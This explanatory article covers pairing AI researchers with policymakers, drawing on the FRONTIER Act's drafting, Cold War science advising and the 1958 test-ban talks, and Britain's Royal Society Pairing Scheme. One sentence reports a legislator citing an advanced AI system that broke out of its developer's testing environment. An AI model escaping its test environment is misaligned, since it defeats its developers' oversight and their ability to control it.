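# Pairing technical AI researchers with policy practitioners for mutual mentoring

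## What pairing researchers with policymakers means

In AI governance, pairing means bringing a technical researcher and a policy practitioner together so that each learns from the other. A technical researcher's main training is in building, studying or testing AI systems or the hardware they run on. A policy practitioner makes, drafts or advises on public decisions for a living, as legislators, legislative aides, civil servants and policy analysts do. Arrangements range from a few days of shadowing to government institutes where both professions work side by side.

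Suppose a legislative aide must write the sentence that determines which AI models a law covers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members introduced in July 2026, sets coverage by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are further rounds of training, so a researcher would probably read "other substantial modification" as more training of that sort and move on.

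An aide who knows statutes would look up "substantial modification", because a defined term has the same meaning wherever an Act uses it. The bill defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The aide can see that this meaning is unexpected, but may not know that releasing weights takes no training compute. The researcher knows this, and can see that the definition doesn't make sense in a count of training compute. The definition is also circular, because it covers only changes to a "frontier model", which is the term the count is supposed to define.

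The slip may come from copying California's 2025 law on frontier AI, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), which has almost the same sentence but ends it with "material modifications". The federal bill reserves "material modification" for changes to a developer's written safety framework, so its drafters presumably needed another word and picked one they had also defined. A court might well disregard the slip, and the bill would have the Commerce Department write criteria for what counts. Still, a researcher and a policymaker would probably have caught it if they had spent an hour on the bill together.

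The aide can also teach the researcher to ask whether a legal definition can be applied before a model is trained, which machine learning courses do not cover. A researcher who dislikes using compute to define the covered models will often want to define them by what they can do. The California law lists what the state's Department of Technology must weigh before it recommends a new definition, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A test of abilities does badly on the first count because nobody can run it on a model that does not exist yet.

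### Two professions and their clocks

Scholars of research use have long described researchers and policymakers as "two communities". The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) explains that researchers are rewarded for reliable knowledge about the world, including its complications, while policymakers are rewarded for feasible responses to pressing problems. Researchers tend to add complexity, put off conclusions and speak in probabilities. Political actors want a lesson they can communicate and act on, and they tend to speak in plain assertions.

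The Council itself called the division an oversimplification, and noted that it has never produced a systematic explanation of when policymakers use research. Some people also belong to both groups. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI.

Research and policymaking clash most obviously over timing, and the usual complaint that research comes too late for the decision describes only part of the problem. Legislative work has long waits and short windows. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments of 5 September 2025 put the Transparency in Frontier AI Act into SB 53, and the bill became law on 29 September. A researcher with a correction to the new text had at most 24 days. Bills in Congress can face long waits. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*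 that Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills to suit the committees' jurisdictions. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee.

The National Research Council was writing about social science, where researchers usually move more slowly than policymakers, but in AI the policymakers can be slower. A developer may release several models while one bill waits for a hearing, so an aide's understanding of the technology goes out of date unless someone keeps updating it. This favours ongoing contact over a single good briefing.

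### Mentoring, advice and lobbying

Most contact between researchers and government is not mutual. *Are research-policy engagement activities informed by policy theory and evidence?* (Hopkins, Oliver and colleagues, 2021) describes three types of approach: linear, in which academics push findings out or governments pull them in; relational, which builds skills and partnerships on both sides; and systems, which tries to change the posts, incentives and leadership that both sides work within. Mutual mentoring is relational. A researcher who testifies at a hearing is taking a linear approach and may learn nothing about lawmaking.

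One-way advice, such as testimony at a hearing, works well when the policymaker already knows the question. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters credited input from researchers, experts and civil society with improving the bill after its first draft. But such advice tends to miss problems like the one with "substantial modification", because the aide has no reason to ask about them and the researcher has no reason to look for them.

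Lobbying can be hard to separate from mentoring. In November 2026, the law firm Baker Botts reported in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* that the AI developer Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. An aide could learn a lot from the accurate technical knowledge such a draft can contain. But lobbying and mentoring have different standards of success. If a legislator fully understands the draft and then rejects it, the lobbying has failed, even though a mentor would be satisfied with that result. The distinction is less clear in practice because an adviser may have an employer or funder with a stake in the outcome, and the California analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the bill's source. So it matters who pays for a pairing and whether the researcher arrives with a preferred text.

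### Five forms of pairing

Pairings come in five main forms. In an exchange visit, a researcher spends time in a government office, a policy practitioner spends time in a laboratory, or both, as in the British scheme where scientists and officials shadow each other. An embedded adviser is a technical expert who works inside a policymaking office for months or years. A course teaches policy practitioners about AI, or researchers about government. In a joint project, both professions contribute to a shared product. A mixed institution permanently employs members of both professions. These forms differ in how long the contact lasts, whether the two sides make something together, and whether both sides learn.

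| Form | Length of contact | Shared product | Learning in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange visit | Days to weeks | Usually none | Yes, if each side visits the other |
| Embedded adviser | Months to years | Sometimes: briefings or draft text for the host office | Yes, though the adviser's home institution may learn little |
| Course | Hours to weeks | Rarely | Mostly from teacher to pupil |
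| Joint project | As long as the work takes | Always: a paper, a test, a draft rule | Yes, if both professions shape the product |
| Mixed institution | Years, with no planned end | Many | Yes, through daily work |

The last column describes what each form makes possible, but in practice the benefits are often lopsided. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, gathered the available programme evaluations from every field of policy. They found that courses for decision-makers were often too academic, and participants struggled to apply the skills. Placements in government benefited the researcher but not the institution that had sent them, and the host mostly gained a temporary extra worker. Joint research tended to benefit researchers more than their partners unless it was well governed and managed.

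Hopkins and colleagues found that schemes to build researchers' policy skills, such as fellowships and secondments, mostly run for 3 to 12 months. That is long enough for a fellow in California's legislature to see a bill's final weeks, but a fellow in Congress could easily arrive after a bill is drafted and leave before the vote.

### What one side takes from the other

The standard vocabulary for research use comes from the scholar Carol Weiss, who distinguished seven ways of understanding it in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Two of the categories that later scholars drew from her work matter most for pairings.

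Instrumental use is research that changes the content of a particular decision. SB 53 is a fairly clean example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier and broader bill in 2024, then convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement that report's recommendations. (The advocacy groups had a hand in it as well, so the report was one input among several.)

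Research is used conceptually when it changes how a policymaker understands a problem without determining any decision. For example, an aide who thinks of a released AI model as a finished product might learn from a researcher that developers keep training models after release. This wouldn't immediately change any clause of a bill, but it would lead the aide to ask, when reading later bills, what happens to a model after its first inspection. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career between research and policy, reports Weiss's view that officials use research more to orient themselves to problems than to find solutions. She adds that conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

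It is also much harder to detect. When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it, Representative Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and argued that such incidents should not be kept secret. The incident may have changed how she saw the problem, or it may have given her an argument for a bill she already supported, which would be what Weiss called tactical use. Nobody can tell which from a press statement, and the National Research Council doubted that policymakers themselves could make sharp distinctions about how they use knowledge.

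Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by working alongside others and find hard to write down. A policy practitioner who sits with a team running an evaluation (a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do) may see a score change because somebody reworded the instructions, and will then read published scores more carefully. A researcher in a legislative office learns whose objection can stop a draft and when it is too late to object. Government Science and Engineering's *What works to promote academic-policy engagement?* (2022), a British civil service blog post about the Oliver study, lists familiarity with how policymaking works and relationships that outlast the placement among the often-discussed benefits for academics on secondment. It also raises the question of whether secondments deliver these benefits, or whether something simpler would.

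### When a collaboration counts as lasting

A lasting collaboration is one that outlives its first term or grant, as shown by any of a permanent post, repeated joint work, or a surviving institution. For example, after an embedded adviser's year ends, the collaboration has lasted if the office creates a permanent technical job, even if somebody else fills it, or if the adviser and a former colleague write a second and a third paper together. Staying in touch is a poor test because participants nearly always say they did, so a yearly lunch does not count, even if it is useful.

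The test is deliberately hard for friendships to pass. Oliver and colleagues found that most of the efforts to build durable links they examined rested on ties between individual researchers and policymakers, with people going beyond their job descriptions to maintain them. Such ties are valuable, but they disappear when an aide changes jobs or a member loses a seat. Passing the test doesn't prove that a pairing was any good, since an institution can survive for years without teaching anybody anything. Even a three-day visit can change how a legislator thinks for the rest of a career.

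### How little anyone has measured

The mapping by Oliver and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out what is known about which of the five forms works best. Between December 2019 and September 2020 they searched systematically for organisations that promote contact between research and policy. They aimed to cover Britain comprehensively and sampled high-profile or connected bodies elsewhere. They read websites, strategy documents and published programme evaluations, held a workshop with funders, policymakers and researchers, and surveyed some of the organisations to check for gaps, which added another 162. Two researchers then coded each activity under nine practices, such as disseminating research, building skills or creating posts.

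The final count was 1,923 initiatives run by 513 organisations in over 40 countries, and 57 programme evaluations. The headline share evaluated is 6%, or 141 out of 2,321. This total is higher than 1,923 because one initiative can fall under several practices. The blog post gives 3%, which matches 57 out of 1,923, and the paper gives a range of 3 to 13%. Even at the top of that range, 87% of the activity has no public programme evaluation.

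Only 9 of 253 activities to build researchers' skills had an evaluation, which leaves anyone designing a fellowship with little evidence to use. The share was higher, but still low, for activities to build decision-makers' skills (28 of 252) and for professional partnerships (28 of 286). Many of the evaluations were end-of-project summaries, often written by people who had worked on the project. Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on social outcomes, or even on whether decision-makers used evidence.

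This is weak grounds for saying that pairings fail, and Oliver and colleagues warn against that reading. They could not see unpublished programme evaluations. Their search also ended before Britain and the United States had set up government AI institutes, and it covered fields from policing to public health. But it does mean that any confident claim about what works or doesn't has very little evidence behind it.

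Oliver and colleagues warn that badly aimed initiatives waste money and time and compete for the same policymakers' limited attention. An official who has had a poor experience may also be less receptive to the next academic. Competition can favour researchers who are already well resourced or whose views are comfortable to hear. Oliver and colleagues argue for these harms from how such systems work and did not measure them, so their size is unknown. The risk of favouring well-resourced researchers looks especially plausible for AI, where many of them work for the companies that the rules would bind.

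## Cold War scientists as government advisers

Programme evaluations are scarce, but historians have studied closely how American scientists advised their government during the Cold War. Three bodies gave much of that advice. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) served the White House from 1957 to 1973, the academic scientists of JASON have studied problems for defence agencies since 1960, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote reports for Congress until 1995. Each put scientists in regular contact with decision-makers, though none was founded for mutual mentoring.

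### PSAC, JASON and the OTA

When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the White House had one source of independent scientific advice, a low-profile committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization. Within a month, President Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and put James Killian, the president of MIT, in charge, according to a paper in the Ford Presidential Library. Most of its members were physicists. Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974) reports that the eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and came to Washington two days a month.

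The president and his staff set many of the questions, some of them very broad. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian, 1986*, Killian recalled Eisenhower asking the committee's predecessor how science could help prevent a surprise attack. The physicist Richard Garwin, who served on PSAC, traces the U-2 spy plane and the CORONA spy satellites to the resulting study (Garwin, in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*). The chairman learned politics fastest because he was also the president's full-time science adviser and dealt with the secretaries of state and defence, while ordinary members served about 24 days a year.

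JASON kept further from politics. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), the physicist John Wheeler proposed that a few dozen leading academics give the government blunt advice, and the first members, all physicists, met in the summer of 1960. Each summer, 40 to 50 members spend six weeks in La Jolla, California, working on problems that agencies bring them, according to Physics Today's *JASON courts new sponsor after DARPA cancels contract*. The pay helped with recruitment. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) reports that many academic physicists of the period more than doubled their salaries by consulting. Members who returned every summer could get to know an agency's programmes well, but they would usually be back at their universities when officials made decisions.

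Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly to get technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch. Its full-time analysts, with help from outside experts, produced about 750 publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The Center for Study of Responsive Law lists who could commission a study: a committee chair (acting alone or for the senior minority member), a majority of a committee, the OTA's board, or the OTA's director in consultation with the board. Six Democrats and six Republicans sat on the board. To keep both parties' trust, analysts learned to set out risks and benefits without telling Congress what to do. Members on opposite sides of an issue could then cite the same report, as an article on Bunk points out.

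This neutrality did not save the OTA. The new Republican majority removed its funding in 1995, a saving that *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (Harvard Ash Center, 2024) calls "largely symbolic". *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* records that supporters of the cut argued the Congressional Research Service could probably take over much of the work. The office still exists in law (Graves and Schuman, *Fact Sheet*, 2019), so Congress could restart it by funding it. Meanwhile, individual technologists in congressional offices do some of what it did.

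JASON has twice come close to the same end. It first lost its contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in a dispute over its membership, but found another sponsor. In March 2019 the Pentagon dropped its plan for a new contract two days before the old one expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* quotes an official who did not know the reason for the decision. The agency in charge of nuclear warheads then stepped in with a short-term contract, according to Physics World. JASON could survive because several agencies wanted its work, whereas PSAC had one client and the OTA had one source of money. Any government AI centre that depends on a single department has the same weakness.

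### The Geneva conference of 1958

The nuclear test ban talks are the best-documented case of scientists and diplomats learning from each other, often painfully. Since 1946 the United States had wanted a working inspection system before any nuclear agreement, while the Soviet Union had wanted the ban first. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how Eisenhower tried to get around this disagreement by having scientists from both sides agree on a monitoring system before the diplomats met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted the proposal in May 1958.

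PSAC had advised in April that a lasting halt to testing would preserve an American technical lead, according to a declassified account in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. Officials in Washington gave much less thought to how to detect cheating. When the physicist Hans Bethe presented a panel's findings to the National Security Council that month, the council spent about 40 minutes on the military effects of a ban and about five on detection, although detection took up half of the panel's report. Jacobson and Stein (1966), who interviewed most of the American scientists involved, report this in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the delegates to treat the conference as a "purely scientific technical job". One of their few political instructions was to insist on a "worldwide" system, so that it would cover China without naming it.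 The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

The hardest technical problem was underground testing, because seismic waves are the only long-distance evidence of an explosion that releases no radioactive debris. Detecting the waves is easier than identifying what caused them. The American network could already detect nearly all underground explosions of 10 kilotons or more (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15). However, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reported that the network could not identify them as nuclear.

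To tell explosions from earthquakes, most American seismologists relied on the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outward on every side, so every station should record an initial push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations usually record a pull. One reliable reading of a pull therefore rules out an explosion. But the first movement is faint and can be lost in background noise at distant stations. If no station records a pull, the event may have been an explosion or an earthquake whose pulls were too weak to read. More stations reduce the number of doubtful events, and inspectors have to visit the rest to look for debris.

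In 1958 the experts had data from only one deep underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before. The test was not designed to answer questions about detection. A station in Alaska, 2,350 miles away, recorded a signal that its staff might have overlooked if they had not known the test was coming. Even investigators who knew exactly where the device had exploded took more than two months to find radioactive material.

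The number of monitoring stations a test-ban treaty needs depends on the smallest explosion they must detect. Setting that threshold is a political choice about acceptable risk, but the US administration left it to the scientists in Geneva, who considered three possible networks.

| Proposal | Control posts worldwide | Performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, identifies 5% of 1-kiloton explosions, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 |
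| First Western system | About 650 | Identifies 90% of 1-kiloton explosions |
| Compromise | About 170 on land, plus ships | Recognises about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few at 1 kiloton |

James Fisk, the PSAC member who led the Americans, suggested a report that listed all three systems with their strengths and limits. His Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only one system. Fisk asked Washington whether the compromise was an acceptable risk but got no assurance. On 11 August the two sides agreed anyway on the compromise system, which had 170 to 180 posts. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions.

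### How the figures came apart

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report. By the time talks opened on 31 October, the United States had set off seven more underground explosions, five of which produced useful seismic data. The direction of first motion proved harder to read than the experts had assumed, and earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size were about twice as common as they had estimated. The agreed network would therefore be only as effective for explosions of roughly 20 kilotons as the experts had expected it to be for explosions of 5 kilotons.

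American negotiators handed over the new data in January 1959 without proposing what to do about it. According to Jacobson and Stein, Eisenhower felt he had to tell the other side the truth, and officials expected opponents of a ban to leak the data if he didn't. Some in the State Department also doubted that the government could agree on reasonable changes to the network. The Soviet delegate accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send ten times as many inspection teams. At home, *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (State Department, Office of the Historian) records that PSAC's chairman asked a panel to find ways to improve the network without adding manned posts.

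Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, then calculated that setting off a nuclear test in a very large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. In ordinary rock, an explosion crushes and pushes the material around it, which sends out strong waves. When the same device explodes in a very large cavity, the pressure on the walls may be low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. A country that could secretly dig a large enough cavity might hide an explosion twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

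Bethe had presented a paper at Geneva arguing that this kind of muffling would not work. He favoured a ban, and the new theory weakened the case for one, but he accepted it and defended it to the Soviet scientists in 1959. Fedorov asked why Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who defended the theory alongside Bethe, had come at all, since Latter had co-written a book against a ban. It was fair to question Latter's motive, but his motive didn't affect the physics, and Bethe's support is good evidence that the theory was more than a tactic against a ban.

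The 1959 meeting, which the diplomats had called to review the new data, shows how much politics can fit inside a technical choice. The two delegations fitted different lines to the same American explosions, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the explosive yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07, but differ by about half a magnitude at 1 kiloton, giving 3.65 and 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each whole step down in magnitude, so that difference greatly changes the number of earthquakes above the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans counted 25,000 a year, while the Soviets counted 7,400, and later 3,000.

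Much of the disagreement was about which measurements to trust. The Soviet seismologists threw out those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable, and from two Californian stations with low readings. The Americans kept all the measurements and accused the Soviets of statistical tricks. Barth found that every scientist sided with his own country, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether they wanted a ban. He found no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions did not tell anyone to disagree. It seems more likely that each side found its own interpretation of uncertain data persuasive.

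### What each side learned

The scientists learned that the numbers in their report became commitments once the other side had signed it. Many of the Western experts apparently did not realise at first that diplomats would negotiate from the report. They refused to discuss who would staff the posts because that was "political", but their figure of 170 to 180 posts was political too, and it remained the basis for negotiation for three years. When American scientists returned to Geneva in 1959 to discuss tests in space, they chose their words more carefully and recommended several possible systems.

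The lesson for the diplomats was that a precise-looking estimate can change a great deal. Dulles knew in 1958 that no network would catch everything, but Jacobson and Stein doubt that he and his colleagues understood that, with so little data, the next few tests could overturn the conclusions. The new data took Dulles aback. The estimates then moved in the other direction. By 1962, American scientists had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170, because the old figure rested on records from 1932 and 1936. They had also found that seismographs in deep holes were five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface.

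Some results were confusing. In December 1961, the United States exploded a nuclear device 1,200 feet underground in New Mexico. American scientists relying on the seismic signals alone would have placed it 80 miles deep and concluded it was an earthquake.

Historians disagree about who was at fault in 1958. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, writing in 1962, thought the American scientists had made serious errors because they lacked political guidance. Jacobson and Stein judge the technical work about as good as anyone could have done with the available knowledge, and put more of the blame on officials who never decided what risk they would accept. They seem right to me about Fisk's unanswered question, which a physicist had no authority to settle.

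By the time President Kennedy took office in 1961, some career diplomats understood the basics of the science. In 1962 his officials compared several possible treaties, with detection estimates for each. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, so it needed no control posts. Barth adds that US defence funding for seismology grew more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The conference failed to produce the treaty it was meant for, but it helped turn seismology from a small academic field into a large one that governments kept using.

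### Confidential advice and public dissent

Because the government wanted the question of muffling argued openly, Bethe could change his mind about it in front of Congress and the Soviets. PSAC members were in a harder position when they disagreed with a decision the president had already made. A president who expects his advisers to criticise him in public will probably stop consulting them. But if they keep quiet, Congress may vote without hearing from the people who know most.

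The dispute over the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner, put Garwin in this position. In 1969 he chaired a White House review that recommended ending federal support. The administration kept the report confidential and continued to ask Congress for money. Garwin, still a PSAC member, testified against the aircraft in 1970, drawing on public information rather than the report. Congress ended the funding in 1971. The White House released the report only later, after a lawsuit.

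Garwin defended himself by saying that confidentiality covered what he had told the president, and that he remained free to argue from public facts. This rule is workable, but legislators listened to him partly because he was a presidential adviser, and the White House could reasonably feel that he was using the position against it. He could have resigned first, but would then have lost any chance of changing the policy from inside.

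Missile defence caused a wider split. Bethe and Garwin argued against an earlier system in *Scientific American* in 1968, explaining how an attacker could defeat it with decoys. When President Nixon proposed a new system called Safeguard in 1969, former science advisers, who had more freedom to speak than Garwin did, opposed it publicly. A senior Pentagon official told senators that he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a former PSAC member. Panofsky then corrected the record, testifying that they had met by chance at an airport and that he opposed the system. An amendment against Safeguard failed that August on a tied Senate vote.

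Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973. *President's Science Advisory Committee*, an article on the reference site WordDisk, attributes this to his frustration with the committee's lack of support for his plans, including one member's public dissent. He was also cutting the White House staff at the time, so the dissent was probably one reason among several. The OTA avoided the problem by publishing its reports and making no recommendations.

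### How far the likeness to AI goes

Writers on AI governance have mostly used the nuclear record to think about treaties. Matthijs Maas argued in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. Geneva is mixed evidence for this. The experts' report got the United States into negotiations it might otherwise never have entered, but the experts then split by nationality.

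Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that verifying limits on AI development could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control, if governments prepare inspection methods in advance. The test-ban talks support that condition. In 1958 the experts recommended a type of control station that had no prototype until October 1960.

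The comparison with AI is weakest on where the experts work. Cold War advisers also had conflicts of interest. Most scientists in American security policy worked for the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, and both opposed a stand-alone test ban. But because these were government agencies, the president could order a nuclear explosion, collect the data and give it to the Soviet Union even if the agencies disliked its implications.

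Companies hold most of the expertise on frontier AI, along with the models, the training records and many of the test results. An outside adviser can examine this material only as far as the company agrees or the law requires. The President's Science Advisory Committee could recruit university physicists who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, but few academics have trained a frontier model. Government consulting also raised a physicist's income, while a researcher who leaves a leading AI company for public service will usually take a pay cut.

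Dissent would also be harder. Garwin worked for IBM, which did not build airliners. An AI company's employee who advised a government and then testified against the company's plans could lose both the job and the advisory post.

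## Scientists and officials who shadow each other in Britain

Since 2001 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, has run a Pairing Scheme that matches working scientists with members of Parliament (MPs), peers and civil servants, who then spend a few days in each other's workplaces. This requires much less of both sides than Cold War advising did in America, where most advisers were eminent scientists and many served for years. Thirty-one scientists took part in the scheme in March 2026, according to the Royal Society's *New MPs, civil servants and scientists swap roles* (2026).

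### From application to return visit

Scientists apply to the Royal Society, which for the 2027 round wants applicants who are based at UK institutions, have at least two years of research experience after a doctorate or the equivalent in industry, and can explain their work to a lay audience. They must agree to host a return visit, and they can take part only once. The application form asks whether they hold a UK passport, because some officials' work requires security clearance. This might keep some AI researchers away from the security teams they most want to see.

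Civil servants apply separately. They must be at middle-management grade or above, have their manager's approval, and plan the shadowing days themselves, according to Government Science and Engineering's *Applications are open for the Royal Society Pairing Scheme* (2025). The Royal Society asks parliamentarians only to be shadowed for two days and to make time for the return visit.

The organisers match people by expertise, interests and career stage, but some matches are much closer than others. In 2025 they sent John Collomosse, a University of Surrey professor who develops technology to counter fake media, to the government's policy team on AI and disinformation, as DECaDE's *Trading places* (2025) announced. Rodolfo Barradas, a transport official, was paired with an engineer who designs foundations for offshore structures. Writing for Government Science and Engineering, he told future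 applicants not to worry about a distant match, since understanding how academia works is useful in any subject.

The scientists then come to London for the "Week in Westminster", which lasts about four days and includes a course in how government works. Garrett (2025), in *My experience*, describes talks on how to submit written evidence to a parliamentary committee and how to contribute to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which writes briefings for members.

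The scientists also do a role-playing exercise. In 2026 they had to advise a minister, under time pressure, on whether new technologies could help prevent whale strandings by 2035. Government Science and Engineering's *Bringing Science and Policy Together* (2026) lists what they had to consider: whether the technology would work, what the alternatives were, how other departments would be affected and what to tell the press. Only the first of these resembles a scientist's usual job. The 2015 exercise was about an outbreak of a fictional respiratory disease (Thorne, 2015).

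Shadowing takes up two days of the week. The scientist follows the partner to meetings and committee hearings, and if the partner is an MP, often to Prime Minister's Questions. Some MPs also invite their scientist to the constituency. Brian Iddon, then the MP for Bolton South East, recounts in *Pairing of Members of Parliament with Scientists* (2009) that he had the biologist Chris Knight sit in on one of his advice sessions for local residents.

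The policymaker returns the visit later in the year. Barradas went to the University of Southampton, where he watched a ship test in a towing tank and heard about research on air quality at sea. Both were probably more useful to a transport official than his partner's work on foundations. Iddon saw how Knight's laboratory breeds yeast to tolerate alcohol, and gave Knight's colleagues a talk on science in Parliament. A return visit like this can teach something about politics to the whole laboratory, not only to the scientist who did the shadowing.

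### What participants say they learned

In November 2014 the Society matched Ruth Aylett, a professor at Heriot-Watt University who works on AI and robotics, with Ian Murray, a Labour MP from Edinburgh who was his party's spokesman on trade and investment. Both wrote about it afterwards. In *Royal Society Pairing Scheme*, Aylett (2015) said she had applied because she feared that politicians would base policy on sensational stories about robots taking over the world and ignore the privacy and security problems that AI was already causing.

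Aylett concluded that Murray had very little time to master new material. He received 700 emails a day, had one clerical assistant to help with them, and had no training for the job. On the day they met, he was standing in for a colleague at short notice and reading out the colleague's speech. She was more encouraged by a committee hearing on biometrics. She thought the MPs questioned the witnesses reasonably well, but she couldn't work out how a scientist would get invited to give evidence.

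The week also led her to email POST, which she hadn't known about before, to suggest a briefing on AI and robotics. A few weeks later someone there rang to say that its board would consider the idea, and they talked at length about what the briefing might cover.

Murray wrote that he had previously seen robots and AI only in films. This was his third pairing, and he thought all MPs should take part. He did not mention anything specific he had learned about AI, and wrote more about Alan Turing and the importance of science in general. But he had not yet seen Aylett's laboratory, which he planned to visit in February 2015.

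An MP paired with a researcher also hears only that person's opinions. Aylett called the idea of an AI takeover an improbable fantasy, but other AI researchers take it seriously. An MP who joins the scheme again will probably meet someone from another field, as Murray did when he went from carbon capture to AI, and so won't get a second opinion on the same subject.

A politician can also learn from a scientist who has no facts to offer on the policy in question. Gisela Stuart, a Birmingham MP, spent a week in 2012 with Joanna Parish, who studies a virus that causes cancer. In *Royal Society Pairing Scheme* (Stuart and Parish, 2013), Stuart recalled having to answer the simple questions "how" and "why". She wrote that politicians are used to sharing their certainties, and that people rarely asked her how she had reached a view.

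Parish wanted to know how government made the decisions on research funding and human tissue that affected her work. The talks explained the committees and offices, but she learned most from chatting with Stuart over lunch or coffee. In the House of Commons canteens she could also watch politicians deal with one another informally. Talks can't easily convey such tacit knowledge, though she needed them to make sense of it.

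More recently, the AI researcher Yang Lu shadowed Maeve Fitzmaurice, who leads research on AI opportunities at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Lu wrote in *Bridging Minds* the following month that the visit had made her think the timing of research and the trust of its readers matter as well as its findings. She intended to write short summaries of her work on AI safety and digital trust for non-technical readers, follow government consultations, keep in touch with officials and argue for a human-centred approach to AI.

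Scientists often remark on the pace of politics. When the scheme was still experimental, the physicist Mark Lancaster told the journalist Anna Fazackerley that scientists enjoy working on one thing, while politicians work on 28 things in a day. Katrina Morgan shadowed a civil servant in 2017 and was exhausted just from watching, according to the University of Southampton's *What happens when you mix science with politics?* (2017).

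Officials tend to learn whom they can consult. After the 2026 week, an official at the environment department told the organisers about being more inclined to work with academics after discovering how much they wanted to be involved. Officials who don't know that academics are willing to help won't ask them. Eunice Wong, an adviser on product safety, explained in Government Science and Engineering's *Royal Society Pairing Scheme 2024* (2024) that she had concluded policymakers should talk to scientists at every level.

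Nearly all these accounts were written for the organisers, the writers' own institutions or a parliamentary science magazine, and several appear next to an invitation to apply. Participants who found the week a waste of time therefore had little reason to write one.

### "Political tourism"

The sociologist Alex Smith argued in *The scientist as political tourist* (2012) that a week in Westminster "smacks of political tourism". He compared it with five days of work experience he had done at 19 in an Australian MP's constituency office. Those five days led to a three-year part-time job, which taught him far more about politics than the five days had.

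He also objected to the idea behind the scheme. He thought that pairing a politician with a scientist exaggerates the distance between them and then presents the scheme as the way to close it. It also suggests that politics happens only in Westminster and science only in a laboratory. Sociologists also find politics in local councils, churches, trade unions and pubs, and a scientist who tours Parliament won't see any of that.

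Two readers replied to Smith on the blog. One responded to his remark that British politicians should need no more convincing of the value of science by saying that nobody wins such an argument permanently. The other wrote that politicians most urgently need to understand risk, probability, statistics and the ways people can manipulate data. This reader thought the pairing scheme at least tries to show them how research happens, but considered that less urgent. When the London School of Economics republished the post, a commenter asked why the Society paired politicians with scientists and not with philosophers.

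Smith's own experience partly supports short visits, since the week in the constituency office got him the job. He accepted that a pairing could be a good start, and his complaint is strongest if nothing follows. So he asked how many pairs had gone on to longer conversations. Nobody appears to have published an answer in the nearly fourteen years since.

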